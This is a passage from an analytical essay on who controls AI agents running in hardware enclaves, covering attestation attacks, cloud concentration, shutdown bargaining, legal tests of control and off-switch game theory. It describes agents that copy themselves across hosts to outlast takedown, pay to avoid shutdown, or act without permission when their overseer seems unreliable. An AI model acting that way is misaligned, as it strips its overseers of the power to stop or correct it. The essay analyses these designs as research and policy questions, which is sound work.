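An operator who can forge quotes can run an agent on an unprotected machine and convince everyone that it is in an enclave. He can then read its keys and change its decisions, so he doesn't need to stop it. A FastKitten-style deposit wouldn't deter him either. *Bitcontracts* points out that FastKitten can't tolerate a compromised enclave. In the poker game, the enclave's key controls both the operator's $300 and the players' $300, so an operator who extracted it could take back his deposit and steal the stakes.

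### Proof of Cloud and other endorsements

These attacks require someone to handle the machine, so it matters whose building it is in. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, by Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, explains that an ordinary attestation quote doesn't contain this information. The essay from Ritual's employee gives the example of Google's published firmware for confidential virtual machines. Someone could run it in a basement, and the TDX quote would look the same as one from Google's data centre.

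Rezabek and colleagues propose using an identifier that is unique to each processor and already part of Intel's attestation. If cloud providers published lists of their processors' identifiers, a customer could check that the agent was running on a listed processor. A cryptographic proof could also show that the machine belonged to an approved provider without revealing which one. This would protect the customer's privacy, but someone dealing with an agent on five hosts could not tell whether all five belonged to the same company.

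Intel has published a related scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Any company could do this, including mid-sized ones such as OVH. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel has not yet released the tools.

Proof of Cloud, an alliance that includes Phala, doesn't need the hosting company's signature. At its first level, human witnesses verify that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control. Two further levels would add cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, but neither is in operation. Witnesses have to verify each processor separately, which makes it hard to cover many machines. Smart contracts can't yet read the results.

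According to the essay, every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled which operators could join or began to do so. Secret Network admits machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure without individual approval, while other machines must be on an approved list or be voted in. An operator who wants to join quickly therefore has a reason to choose Azure.

### Many operators on one cloud

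A market can have many operators but few hosts. Marlin invites people to become operators with their own SGX machine or with an account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An operator who uses a cloud account owns no hardware, so the cloud company can also stop the agent.

Suppose a market has 40 operators, 30 of whom rent from Amazon, and a deployer picks five at random. There is about a 91% chance that at least three of the five are on Amazon. Amazon could then stop an agent that needs a majority of its copies running, even if the five operators are unconnected. To avoid this, a deployer has to choose operators by who owns the building, which may not be clear from the names on the marketplace.

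Amazon's Nitro Enclaves increase this concentration because the customer relies on one company both to run the machine and to attest to it. Marlin's market lets anyone become an operator on Nitro, but only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation. Nitro also doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's processors do, so it offers no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access.

### Hetzner and Solana

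On 2 November 2022, the German hosting company Hetzner blocked all Solana blockchain activity on its servers. Solana relies on validators, computers that vote on which transactions to confirm. Each vote counts in proportion to the validator's stake, the tokens people have pledged to it.

The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access* reports that more than 1,000 validators, holding 22% of the network's stake, went offline. Solana's status page showed no outage. The validators and the people who had pledged tokens to them stopped earning rewards until the validators found another host. ForkLog's *Hetzner blocks access to Solana node servers* reports that the share of stake offline was initially 20% and later fell to 3.39%, probably because validators switched providers.

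Hetzner's terms of service already prohibited cryptocurrency activity, and the company had earlier considered banning people who ran Ethereum nodes. Some validators told ForkLog they had received letters demanding that they remove the software. Hetzner was enforcing a rule against a whole category of customers and apparently wasn't targeting any particular validator. A deposit sized to outweigh an operator's trading profits would have made no difference, and a customer with five Hetzner accounts would have lost all five.

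Solana kept running because the remaining validators still held more than two-thirds of the stake, the share it needs to confirm transactions. If another provider hosting 12% of the stake had done the same that day, confirmations would have stopped. This was a realistic danger because, according to ForkLog, Google Cloud developer Sam Padilla found that validators with 65% of the stake were on just three platforms, Hetzner, Equinix and Amazon.

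An agent would probably find it harder to recover than a validator would. Every validator works from the same public record, so a replacement can download what it missed. An agent's keys and memory are private, so an agent on a single Hetzner server could have resumed only from a backup held elsewhere.

### Open hosting or known data centres

The argument for known data centres is strongest for agents that hold valuable secrets. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and layers of access control, and fitting a device to a server there would involve several people, any of whom might reveal it. An anonymous operator can fit one at home in 15 minutes. A large company also has little to gain from making one agent miss a trade, whereas an anonymous operator might have rented out the machine for that purpose.

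Supporters of open hosting point out that guards don't prevent a company from closing an account, as Hetzner showed. If only a handful of companies can host agents, a change in their terms or an order from one government could remove most agents of a certain kind. The same companies can also receive secret legal demands, such as national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. US authorities issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023, according to the essay.

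One reader replied to the essay by asking whether it meant that TEEs don't work and everyone should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author answered that today's TEEs can't be trusted when an attacker has the machine, and that large cloud companies currently make up for this weakness. The author accepted the resulting concentration as a drawback and hoped that endorsements from smaller hosting companies would reduce it.

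Running an agent on more hosts makes it harder to stop, but also easier to rob if every host holds a full copy of its keys. Splitting the keys among the hosts avoids this added risk of theft, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns that it slows the system down and adds network traffic.

For an agent with money, theft is usually worse than a stoppage, because stolen money rarely comes back, while a stopped agent can resume if its deployer has prepared for it. Such an agent would do best to keep its keys in known data centres belonging to at least three unrelated companies, preferably in different countries. It could still use an open market for work that doesn't require secrets, such as storing encrypted backups and watching for missed heartbeats, because an anonymous operator who opened up one of those machines couldn't get at its money.

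## Whether the power to shut down amounts to control

According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), people's ability to control a robot ultimately depends on their capacity to switch it off. But an off switch may be necessary for control without being sufficient. Someone who can switch off an ordinary robot can usually also open it up, read its memory and reprogram it. The operator of a machine hosting an enclave can still shut the agent down but, if the hardware works as designed, can do none of those other things, so this case shows how much control an off switch gives by itself.

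### Ending, vetoing, directing and owning

Consider an operator who can cut the power and do nothing else.

Ending an agent means stopping it for good. The operator can do this only if nobody can restore the agent on another machine.

To veto an act is to prevent it while leaving the agent free to do others. A power cut is a clumsy veto because it blocks everything the agent was about to do, and the operator has to know when the act is coming. Suppose he knows that the agent pays its supplier at 09:00 every Friday. If he cuts the power at 08:55 and restores it at noon, the agent may pay three hours late. The same cut would completely veto a vote in a ballot that closes at 09:00, because the agent couldn't vote late. But the operator can't single out a trade that the agent has planned in private, because he doesn't know when it will happen.

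Directing an agent means choosing what it does. If the agent is about to order from one supplier and the operator prefers another, he can cut the power to prevent the order, but he can't make the agent order from the supplier he prefers. Cutting the power lets him choose only between what the agent decided and whatever happens when it does nothing. Sometimes he benefits from the agent doing nothing. For example, if a lending contract will sell the agent's collateral unless the agent adds money, an operator who wants to buy that collateral cheaply can cause the sale by cutting the power. He then decides the outcome without directing the agent. An operator who can also restart the agent comes closer to directing it, because he can choose among several of its decisions.

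Owning an asset roughly means being able to use it, keep others from using it, and transfer it. If the only key to a $40,000 wallet is in the enclave, the operator can keep everyone from the money by shutting down the machine, but can't spend it or give it to anyone. Nous Research proposes that true property is whatever one can independently defend. By that standard, tee_hee_he owned its password during its first week, because it could keep the password from everyone else. It never owned its running time, because the operator could shut down the machine.

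### The argument from threats

An operator who can't give an agent orders might get the same result with a threat. The argument that he therefore controls it goes like this:

1. Anyone who can end an agent can threaten to end it.
2. An agent that values continuing will change its behaviour to keep running.
3. Anyone who can change an agent's behaviour in this way controls the agent.
4. So the host operator controls the agent.

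Premise 1 holds only if the agent can receive the threat. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat is useless against someone who can't receive it. An agent whose code accepts only invoices signed by one supplier will never learn that the operator wants money. If the code is public and the enclave passes attestation, the operator can see that a threat would be pointless.

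Few useful agents are this isolated. An agent that answers customers or reads social media takes messages from strangers, and the operator can pose as one. He could also influence the agent without messaging it, by cutting the power for an hour after every trade that goes against him. An agent that records its outages and looks for patterns might learn to avoid those trades.

It is easier to stop an agent from giving in to threats than to stop it from hearing them. If the agent's money sits in a smart contract that pays only approved suppliers, the agent cannot pay a ransom even if it believes a threat. The operator could still demand something other than money, such as approval of his grant application.

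Premise 2 doesn't apply to an agent that is indifferent to stopping. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. It concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g. Thornley assumes that the agent cares about the likely results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself. Under this and five other assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

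An agent could prevent a shutdown by paying the operator a ransom. Suppose that finishing a task is worth $50 to the agent, that being stopped is worth nothing, and that there is a 20% chance the operator will cut the power. Removing that chance is worth 0.2 × $50 = $10, so the agent would pay up to $10, while an agent indifferent to being shut down would pay nothing.

Indifference is hard to achieve, however. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stephen Omohundro's argument that a robot with no preference between life and death must still avoid death if dying would prevent it from reaching its goal. Even without fearing for itself, the agent that pays on Fridays would have a reason to avoid shutdown if it worked out that it couldn't pay anyone once stopped. The paper also describes an earlier attempt by Soares and colleagues to design an agent that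 would accept shutdown without otherwise behaving differently. At best, that approach made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, and a business would not want an agent that might shut itself down for no reason.

Even if the agent can't hear threats or doesn't care about them, its users can hear them and do care. The operator can email the users and demand something in return for keeping the machine running. If they can rewrite the agent's instructions, he can direct the agent through them. If the deployer gave up that ability without passing it to anyone, the users can still send him money, but they can't make the agent approve his application, however much they want it to keep running.

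Premise 3 is too strong even when a threat works. People give in to a threat only while they prefer that to the alternative. For example, users who would pay $15 to avoid a stoppage won't pay $40,000 to avoid it.

### A bargaining example

Suppose an agent has a month's work left. The work is worth $100 to its users after they pay the rent, and moving the agent to another host would cost them $15. The operator makes a $5 profit on the month's rent. He says he will switch the agent off unless the users pay an extra $x.

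The users keep $(100 − x) if they pay and $100 − $15 = $85 if they move the agent, so they are better off paying as long as x is below $15. If they have no way to move the agent, refusing leaves them with nothing, so they would pay anything up to $100.

The $15 is the most the users would pay in total. If the work lasted a year and they expected the same demand every month, they would pay at most $1.25 a month (15 ÷ 12), because moving once would be cheaper than paying more. But after they move, the next operator can make the same demand. To lower the $15 limit, the users would have to set up a second host in advance.

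The operator may have to settle for less than the limit, because he also loses if the talks fail. In the simplest version of John Nash's model of bargaining, the two sides share equally whatever they gain by agreeing. Let c be what the users lose if they lose this host, and f the operator's profit. If the talks fail, the users have 100 − c and the operator has nothing. If they agree, the users have 100 − x and the operator has f + x. Agreement therefore gains them c + f between them, and half of that goes to the operator:

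f + x = (c + f) / 2, which means x = (c − f) / 2.

| Users' position | Their loss without this host (c) | Most they would pay | Extra payment with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't move the agent | $100 | $100 | $47.50 |
| They can move it for $15 | $15 | $15 | $5 |
| They have a standby ready | $1 | $1 | −$2, a discount |

When a standby is ready, the operator has more to lose than the users. Their threat to leave is then stronger than his threat to switch off the machine, so they can bargain the rent down. This assumes he can't quickly find another tenant for the machine.

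All of these figures also depend on the users believing the threat. Once they have refused, switching off the agent costs the operator his $5 and gains him nothing. If he cares only about this month's money, he will leave the machine on, and users who realise this can ignore him. The threat is even less believable if he forfeits a deposit for stopping the agent.

The threat is more credible if someone else benefits from the shutdown. If a competitor offers the operator $8 to take the agent offline, he comes out $3 ahead, and the users have to pay him at least $3 more to keep it running. The threat is also more credible if he has many customers. Suppose he hosts 40 agents, and switching off one would persuade the users of each of the other 39 to pay $5. He would gain $195 for a loss of $5, unless those users responded by leaving.

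The operator could also try to commit himself to the shutdown, for example by setting the server to turn off at noon unless the money arrives. He would have to convince the users that he couldn't cancel the timer, which is difficult for someone who owns the machine.

Pausing the agent briefly is cheaper for the operator than destroying it. If he refunds the rent for the time lost, a one-hour pause in a 30-day month costs him $5 ÷ 720, or less than one cent of profit. It costs the users about 14 cents on average, and far more if it comes just before a deadline. He can keep pausing the agent at almost no cost until they pay, so a threat to pause it is more believable than a threat to destroy it.

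### Agents that can pay and agents that can move

In the example, the users pay the ransom or arrange the move. Some researchers expect agents to do both for themselves. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- Operational independence: it works without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it earns and spends enough to keep itself running without a fixed human sponsor.
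- Persistence: it can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its methods when conditions change.

One classification sorts agents into four levels, each of which adds a property. A Level 1 agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and computing power. Shutting down the agent's process or revoking its credentials stops it.

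A Level 2 agent controls its own money and expects to cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_op,

where R is its revenue over some period and C_op is the cost of model queries, tools, computing, transaction fees and failed attempts over the same period. It still depends on one host or account, and shutting that down can disable the agent however much money it has.

A Level 3 agent can rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory to them, and carry on there without human help. Qu and colleagues describe such an agent as a lineage of copies, which persists if

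λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

meaning that new copies start faster than others shut them down. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own code and strategy, test the changes and keep operating when platforms act against it.

Earning money without being able to move makes an agent easier to extort. A Level 1 agent has no money of its own, so the operator has to threaten its sponsor. A Level 2 agent can pay, and it loses everything if it refuses. A Level 3 agent loses little by abandoning any one host, so its operators have little leverage, as in the last row of the table. An agent that people have placed on several hosts has the same advantage over each operator, but it isn't at Level 3 because it doesn't arrange its own replacements.

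The Level 3 condition compares averages, which can hide a weakness shared by every copy. A lineage that starts four copies a week and loses three will grow, but if all the copies run on one cloud company's machines, a single decision by that company can still end the lineage in an afternoon.

### Power that the operator never uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the operator's power to shut down the agent even if the operator never used it or threatened to. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that one person dominates another by having the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not he uses it. Interference is arbitrary, in Pettit's sense, if nothing forces the person interfering to consider the interests of those affected. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The slave may live much as he pleases, but only as long as the master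 remains kindly.

On this account, people who depend on an agent with a single host are worse off even before the operator asks for anything. They might therefore put up with slow service without complaint, or stop the agent from bidding against the operator's friends.

Pettit's opponents hold that only interference makes people less free, a view he traces to Hobbes and Bentham. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have defended a more careful version, in which an unused power matters to the extent that it makes interference likely. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the operator will stop an agent worth $100. The expected loss is $2 a month, so a standby costing $3 a month isn't worth buying on risk alone. For Pettit, the $3 also frees the users from relying on the operator's goodwill. Both views favor buying the standby when the risk is high, but only Pettit's still gives a reason to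 buy it when everybody trusts the operator completely.

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, draws much the same distinction as Pettit. It claims that such agents are hard to override because of their infrastructure, and that they don't depend on a custodian's forbearance. That infrastructure includes "permissionless compute", which anyone, even a smart contract, can buy without an account or a company's consent. Having a choice of sellers makes an agent less dependent on each one. But an agent on a single machine still depends on its operator's forbearance, unless its keys and memory can reach another seller after the operator decides to interfere.

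Rules can make the operator's power less arbitrary without reducing it. If he has to give 48 hours' notice, or forfeits a deposit when he stops an agent without cause, he has to take the users' interests into account. But he can still break the rules and shut the agent down, so the rules restrain him only as far as someone will enforce the penalty.

Pettit's theory concerns people, and it is debatable whether an AI agent makes choices in the sense he means. The agent's users certainly do, so the theory applies to them either way. But it is possible to dominate someone without directing them. A master who never gives an order still dominates his slave, although he does not decide how the slave spends the day. Likewise, an operator can dominate the people who rely on an agent without having any say in what it does for them.

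### Two legal tests

American law has considered something close to this question in two places. One is a dispute over software that nobody can stop.

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that pools people's deposits so outsiders can't easily link a withdrawal to the depositor. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and in 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it. The sanctions statute allows the president to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the central Tornado Cash programs were not property because nobody could own them.

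His reasoning depended on the power to exclude others, which he treated as one of the most essential parts of ownership. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' ability to change or delete at least 20 of the contracts. After that, nobody could stop anyone else from using them. Even with the sanctions in force, the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money.

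The lower court had compared the Tornado Cash contracts to a vending machine. Willett answered that a vending machine's owner has some control over it, since he can change the stock, move the machine, unplug it or destroy it. The developers of Tornado Cash could do none of these things to the contracts.

An enclave's host operator only partly fits this comparison. He is more like the landlord of a building that houses someone else's locked vending machine. He can unplug or destroy the machine, but he can't change its stock. The court didn't have to decide how much control such a landlord has. Its reasoning does suggest that an agent on a single machine would struggle to benefit from the ruling, because one person can shut everyone else out. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* likewise concludes that the reasoning would seem not to apply to organisations that keep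 some control over their networks. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* adds that the ruling leaves the Justice Department's power to investigate and prosecute largely untouched.

The other test comes from Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that US states adopt. Article 12 covers digital assets such as bitcoin. The text in New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026) requires a person to have all of the following powers over an electronic record in order to control it:

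- the power to take substantially all of its benefit;
- the exclusive power to prevent others from taking that benefit;
- the exclusive power to transfer control to someone else.

The person must also be able to show that they have these powers, for example with a cryptographic key. IICLE's *Corporate and Commercial Flashpoints June 2025* (2025) explains that for bitcoin, the benefit is the ability to spend it. A transfer has to take that ability away from the sender, so a deployer who gives an agent a wallet key and keeps a copy hasn't given up control of the money.

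The operator fails this test because he cannot spend or transfer the agent's money. At most, he can prevent others from spending it, and only if no other copy of the key exists.

The operator's off switch probably doesn't take control away from anyone else, either. Under the New York text, two people can share a power and each still count as having it exclusively. If a wallet needs signatures from both its owner and a security company, the owner can still have control, because neither can spend alone. The owner would lose control if the company could spend alone while the owner still needed the company. An operator who can block payments but never make them has less power than that company.

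If the deployer has given up the key to the agent's wallet, it is hard to name anyone who passes the test. Neither the deployer nor the operator can spend the money. The agent can, but Article 12 uses the word "person", and Qu and colleagues note that legal systems don't currently recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. The wallet may therefore have no controller in law, even though the operator can make its contents unusable.

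### What an agent's promise is worth

Attestation can show a stranger what an agent's code will do if it runs, but not that it will run. An operator can therefore make an agent break a promise to buy tokens on Friday by keeping it switched off that day. If the agent had instead promised not to sell its tokens before Friday, it would keep that promise while switched off, provided nobody else has the key.

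Suppose an agent sells insurance against late deliveries. For $60, it promises to pay $1,000 if a shipment arrives late, which happens 5% of the time. If the agent were offline 1% of the time at random, the promise would be worth 0.05 × 0.99 × $1,000 = $49.50 to the customer, almost as much as the $50 it would be worth with no outages. But an operator who shares in the agent's profits can wait until a shipment is late and then cut the power. This makes the promise worthless, even though the agent runs perfectly for every customer who has no claim. A new customer couldn't detect the problem from the agent's uptime record.

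Promises between agents have the same weakness. Suppose one agent agrees to sell a dataset to another for $200. Both run in enclaves, and each checks the other's attestation and reads its code. Neither has to worry that the other intends to cheat, but each still has to trust the other's operator. If the buyer pays first, the seller's operator can cut the power before the data go out, and if the seller delivers first, the buyer's operator can do the same before the payment.

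The agents can avoid this by having a smart contract complete the exchange. The buyer deposits $200 in the contract. The seller sends the buyer the encrypted dataset, then submits the key to the contract, which checks it against a fingerprint the agents agreed on beforehand and pays the seller in the same step. If the key doesn't arrive in time, the contract returns the money. The operator can then prevent the sale by cutting the power, but can't leave one side with both the data and the money.

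The insurance agent could similarly deposit $1,000 in a contract that pays the customer unless proof of an on-time delivery arrives by a set date. This default protects the customer from an operator who wants to avoid the payment, since cutting the power now causes it. But it exposes the insurance agent to an operator who sides with the customer, who could cut the power after an on-time delivery and cause a payment that nobody owes, unless someone else can also submit the proof.

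Using deposits in place of trust also ties up a lot of money. To sell 20 of these policies, the agent would have to lock up $20,000, even though it would expect to pay only one claim of $1,000. An insurer whose customers trusted it could operate with much less.

### Who should hold the switch

The operator's power is useful when an agent does harm. If an agent starts defrauding people, the operator can stop it without having its keys or understanding its code. Stopping a program on a public blockchain is far harder. Hu and Fangting recall that halting a single rogue contract, The DAO, in 2016 required a contested change to the whole Ethereum network.

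A company that runs its own agent on an ordinary machine can usually examine the agent's records before stopping it. The operator of a machine with a sealed enclave has to rely on complaints and the agent's public actions. Someone who wants the agent offline could send the operator false complaints.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when an agent should want someone to be able to switch it off. In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, and the robot is unsure what U is. It can act immediately, which gives the human U. It can switch itself off, which gives 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

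Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with such a human, Δ is never below zero. It is above zero whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the human's decision gives it useful information. A robot whose goal is to help then has a reason to keep its off switch working.

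Suppose the action is worth 60 with probability 0.7 and −100 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately has an expected value of 42 − 30 = 12. The value of waiting depends on who holds the switch. For people who sometimes make mistakes, the paper uses the formula π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), in which a larger β means poorer judgement.

| Who holds the switch | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Someone who stops only harmful actions | 42 |
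| Someone who makes some mistakes (β = 50) | 28.7 |
| Someone with very poor judgement (β = 300) | 10.6 |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 6 |
| A rival who stops only helpful actions | −30 |

In the last three rows, the robot does better by acting without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also compare a shutdown unrelated to the action's value to a lightning strike, because the robot learns nothing from it.

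An operator who stops an agent for maintenance or unpaid rent is much like the lightning, because the reason has nothing to do with how well the agent serves its users. An operator who trades against the agent is the rival, and may gain by stopping it when it is serving them well. The result therefore supports giving an off switch to people who know what the agent's users need and want them to get it. The machine's owner may do neither. But an agent can also serve its users well by cheating strangers. An operator with no stake in the business may then be a better judge of whether to stop it than the users, who profit from the fraud.

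Later models add difficulties that apply especially to enclaves. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. Even an AI that is helping a perfectly rational human then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, and letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less. An enclave creates this gap by design, because it is meant to keep the host from seeing inside. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* allows for a human with several aims that can't be ranked. An operator who has to weigh a stranger's loss against the users' loss may be in that position.

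The operator's switch is also crude, because it can only let the agent continue or shut it down. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the off-switch game, in which the overseer has only those two choices, as a special case. A deployer can provide a more precise control, such as a wallet contract that lets a named group freeze the agent's payments for 24 hours while the agent continues to answer its customers. If the group freezes payments by mistake, the agent loses a day's payments but keeps its memory.

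Protecting an agent from bad operators also makes it harder for good operators to stop the agent. Suppose five companies each host one copy, and the agent needs any three copies running to work. The first operator to discover that the agent is committing fraud can switch off only his own machine. The fraud will continue until he finds at least two of the other hosts and persuades them to switch off theirs.
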